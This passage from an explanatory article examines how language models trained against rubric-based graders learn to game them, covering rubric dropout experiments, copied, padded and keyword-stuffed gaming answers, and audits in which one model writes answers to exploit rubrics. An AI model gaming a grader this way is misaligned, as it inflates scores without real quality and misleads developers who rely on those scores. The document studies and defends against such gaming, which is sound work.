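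Suppose half the criteria are removed each time, and two answers are each 10 points ahead of their group. One owes its lead to a single criterion worth 10 points, so its lead has a standard deviation of 5 points. The other is 1 point ahead on each of ten criteria, so its lead has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Training should therefore favour broad improvement over a single trick. The paper presents this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

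On the town's question, Answer D outscores Answer A only because D mentions the closed well. If dropout removes one of the four original criteria at each step, the two answers tie in one step out of four. Answer D never scores below Answer A, because dropout can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the matcher. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to other questions, using the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA's rubrics for science. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

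| Model size (parameters) | Subject | No dropout | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In the largest science runs, scores without dropout peaked at 67.5 and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria removed, they peaked at 69.8 and fell by 16.4 points. Stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did, but a developer needs a stronger judge to find the peak.

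In medicine, removing 60 per cent of the criteria gave worse results than keeping them all, and so did POW3R, a rival method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. DR Tulu also favours such criteria, but it keeps adding new ones, so its results may not conflict with POW3R's.

Many rubrics state the same requirement several times, so when dropout randomly removes one copy, a trick can still earn credit from the others. The researchers tried grouping criteria with similar wording and removing each group together. If two copies of a requirement each have a 50 per cent chance of being removed independently, both disappear only 25 per cent of the time, while a group disappears 50 per cent of the time. Grouping scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons.

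These gains need more testing. The researchers ran every setting once, except the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria removed, which they ran twice. It scored 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. That difference between identical runs is as large as most of the medical gains. No person judged the answers. The evidence is that Claude disagreed with GPT-4o-mini more and more as training went on.

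### Adding an overall judgement

A developer can also ask a person or a strong model which answer is better, without giving them a list. A reader would probably notice that Answer C recommends nothing and that Answer D rambles. But overall judgements have their own biases. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a single overall score from o3-mini raised the win rate by 12 points but lowered the length-controlled win rate. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also seem to have relied heavily on length.

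Formatting also affects scores. Arena-Hard, another test with a model judge, has a version that adjusts for style. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the *Chasing the Tail* method, its win rate rose by 5.9 points on the ordinary version and 1.5 points on the adjusted one.

It makes sense to use both a coverage score and an overall judgment because they miss different things. A fluent answer that leaves out the reservoir level may impress a reader, but the list of criteria will show the omission. An answer with a false claim about the mayor may satisfy every criterion but put off a reader. In *ResearchQA*, adding coverage ratings to a model's own choice brought it slightly closer to the experts' preferences.

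How to combine them usually depends on cost. The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* cost 20 times as much as the training matcher, so the researchers used it only at intervals. A developer could likewise train on the rubric score and occasionally have a stronger judge, or preferably people, compare answers of similar length without the rubric. The developer could use these comparisons to decide when to stop training.

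### A short audit

Anyone who uses a coverage grader can test it before relying on it:

1. Choose a sample of real questions and write an honest, short answer to each.
2. Write three gaming answers to each question: one made of source sentences that contain listed facts, one that pads the honest answer, and one that is off topic but full of keywords.
3. Have a person confirm that the honest answer is the best of the four.
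4. Score all four with the same matcher, rubric and settings as in normal use.
5. Count the questions on which a gaming answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Ties count as failures, because training would not push a model away from the gaming answer.
6. Score some good answers that resemble gaming, such as a long answer to a question that needs one. If they score badly, the grader is too strict.

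For the town's question, Answer A can serve as the honest answer, Answer C as the copy and Answer D as the padded one. Answer E is off topic:

The town's summer festival takes place beside the reservoir. Leaking tents caused a shortage of seats last winter, so the organisers will pay for repairs before the town considers new restrictions.

| Grader | A (honest) | C (copied) | D (padded) | E (off topic) |
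|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with sentence precision | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Original rubric, loose matcher | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Revised rubric, loose matcher | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Only the revised rubric, with the wider penalty and the recommendation criterion, ranks the honest answer first. This is weak evidence for the rubric because both changes were designed with Answers C and D in mind. Answer D would score 1.00 and beat Answer A again if its three falsehoods were replaced with true details. An audit therefore needs new gaming answers after each repair. Adding gaming answers to a grader's training examples, as researchers did with the medical answer marker ACTA, has the same limitation because the next trick may be different.

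Qin and colleagues automated this kind of audit. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored that answer and an honest one, and Opus 5 checked whether the exploiting answer broke the rules on honesty. Across 150 questions, the attack succeeded against 8 to 26 per cent of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. Qin and colleagues also wrote 48 questions that have clear answers, though 36 of the questions look unanswerable at first, so that an audit can detect rubrics that reward refusing to answer.

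Automated audits have weaknesses too. On 27 of the 45 hard questions, the attack succeeded against some of the six rubrics Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each and failed against others. A test of one rubric is therefore weak evidence about the next one the same model writes. The choice of checker mattered even more. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, the attack's success rate was 33 per cent when Opus 5 checked for dishonesty, 67 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. An audit that uses a model for step 3 should therefore have people check a sample of the model's verdicts. Qin and colleagues did this for 40 verdicts, and the people agreed with 38.
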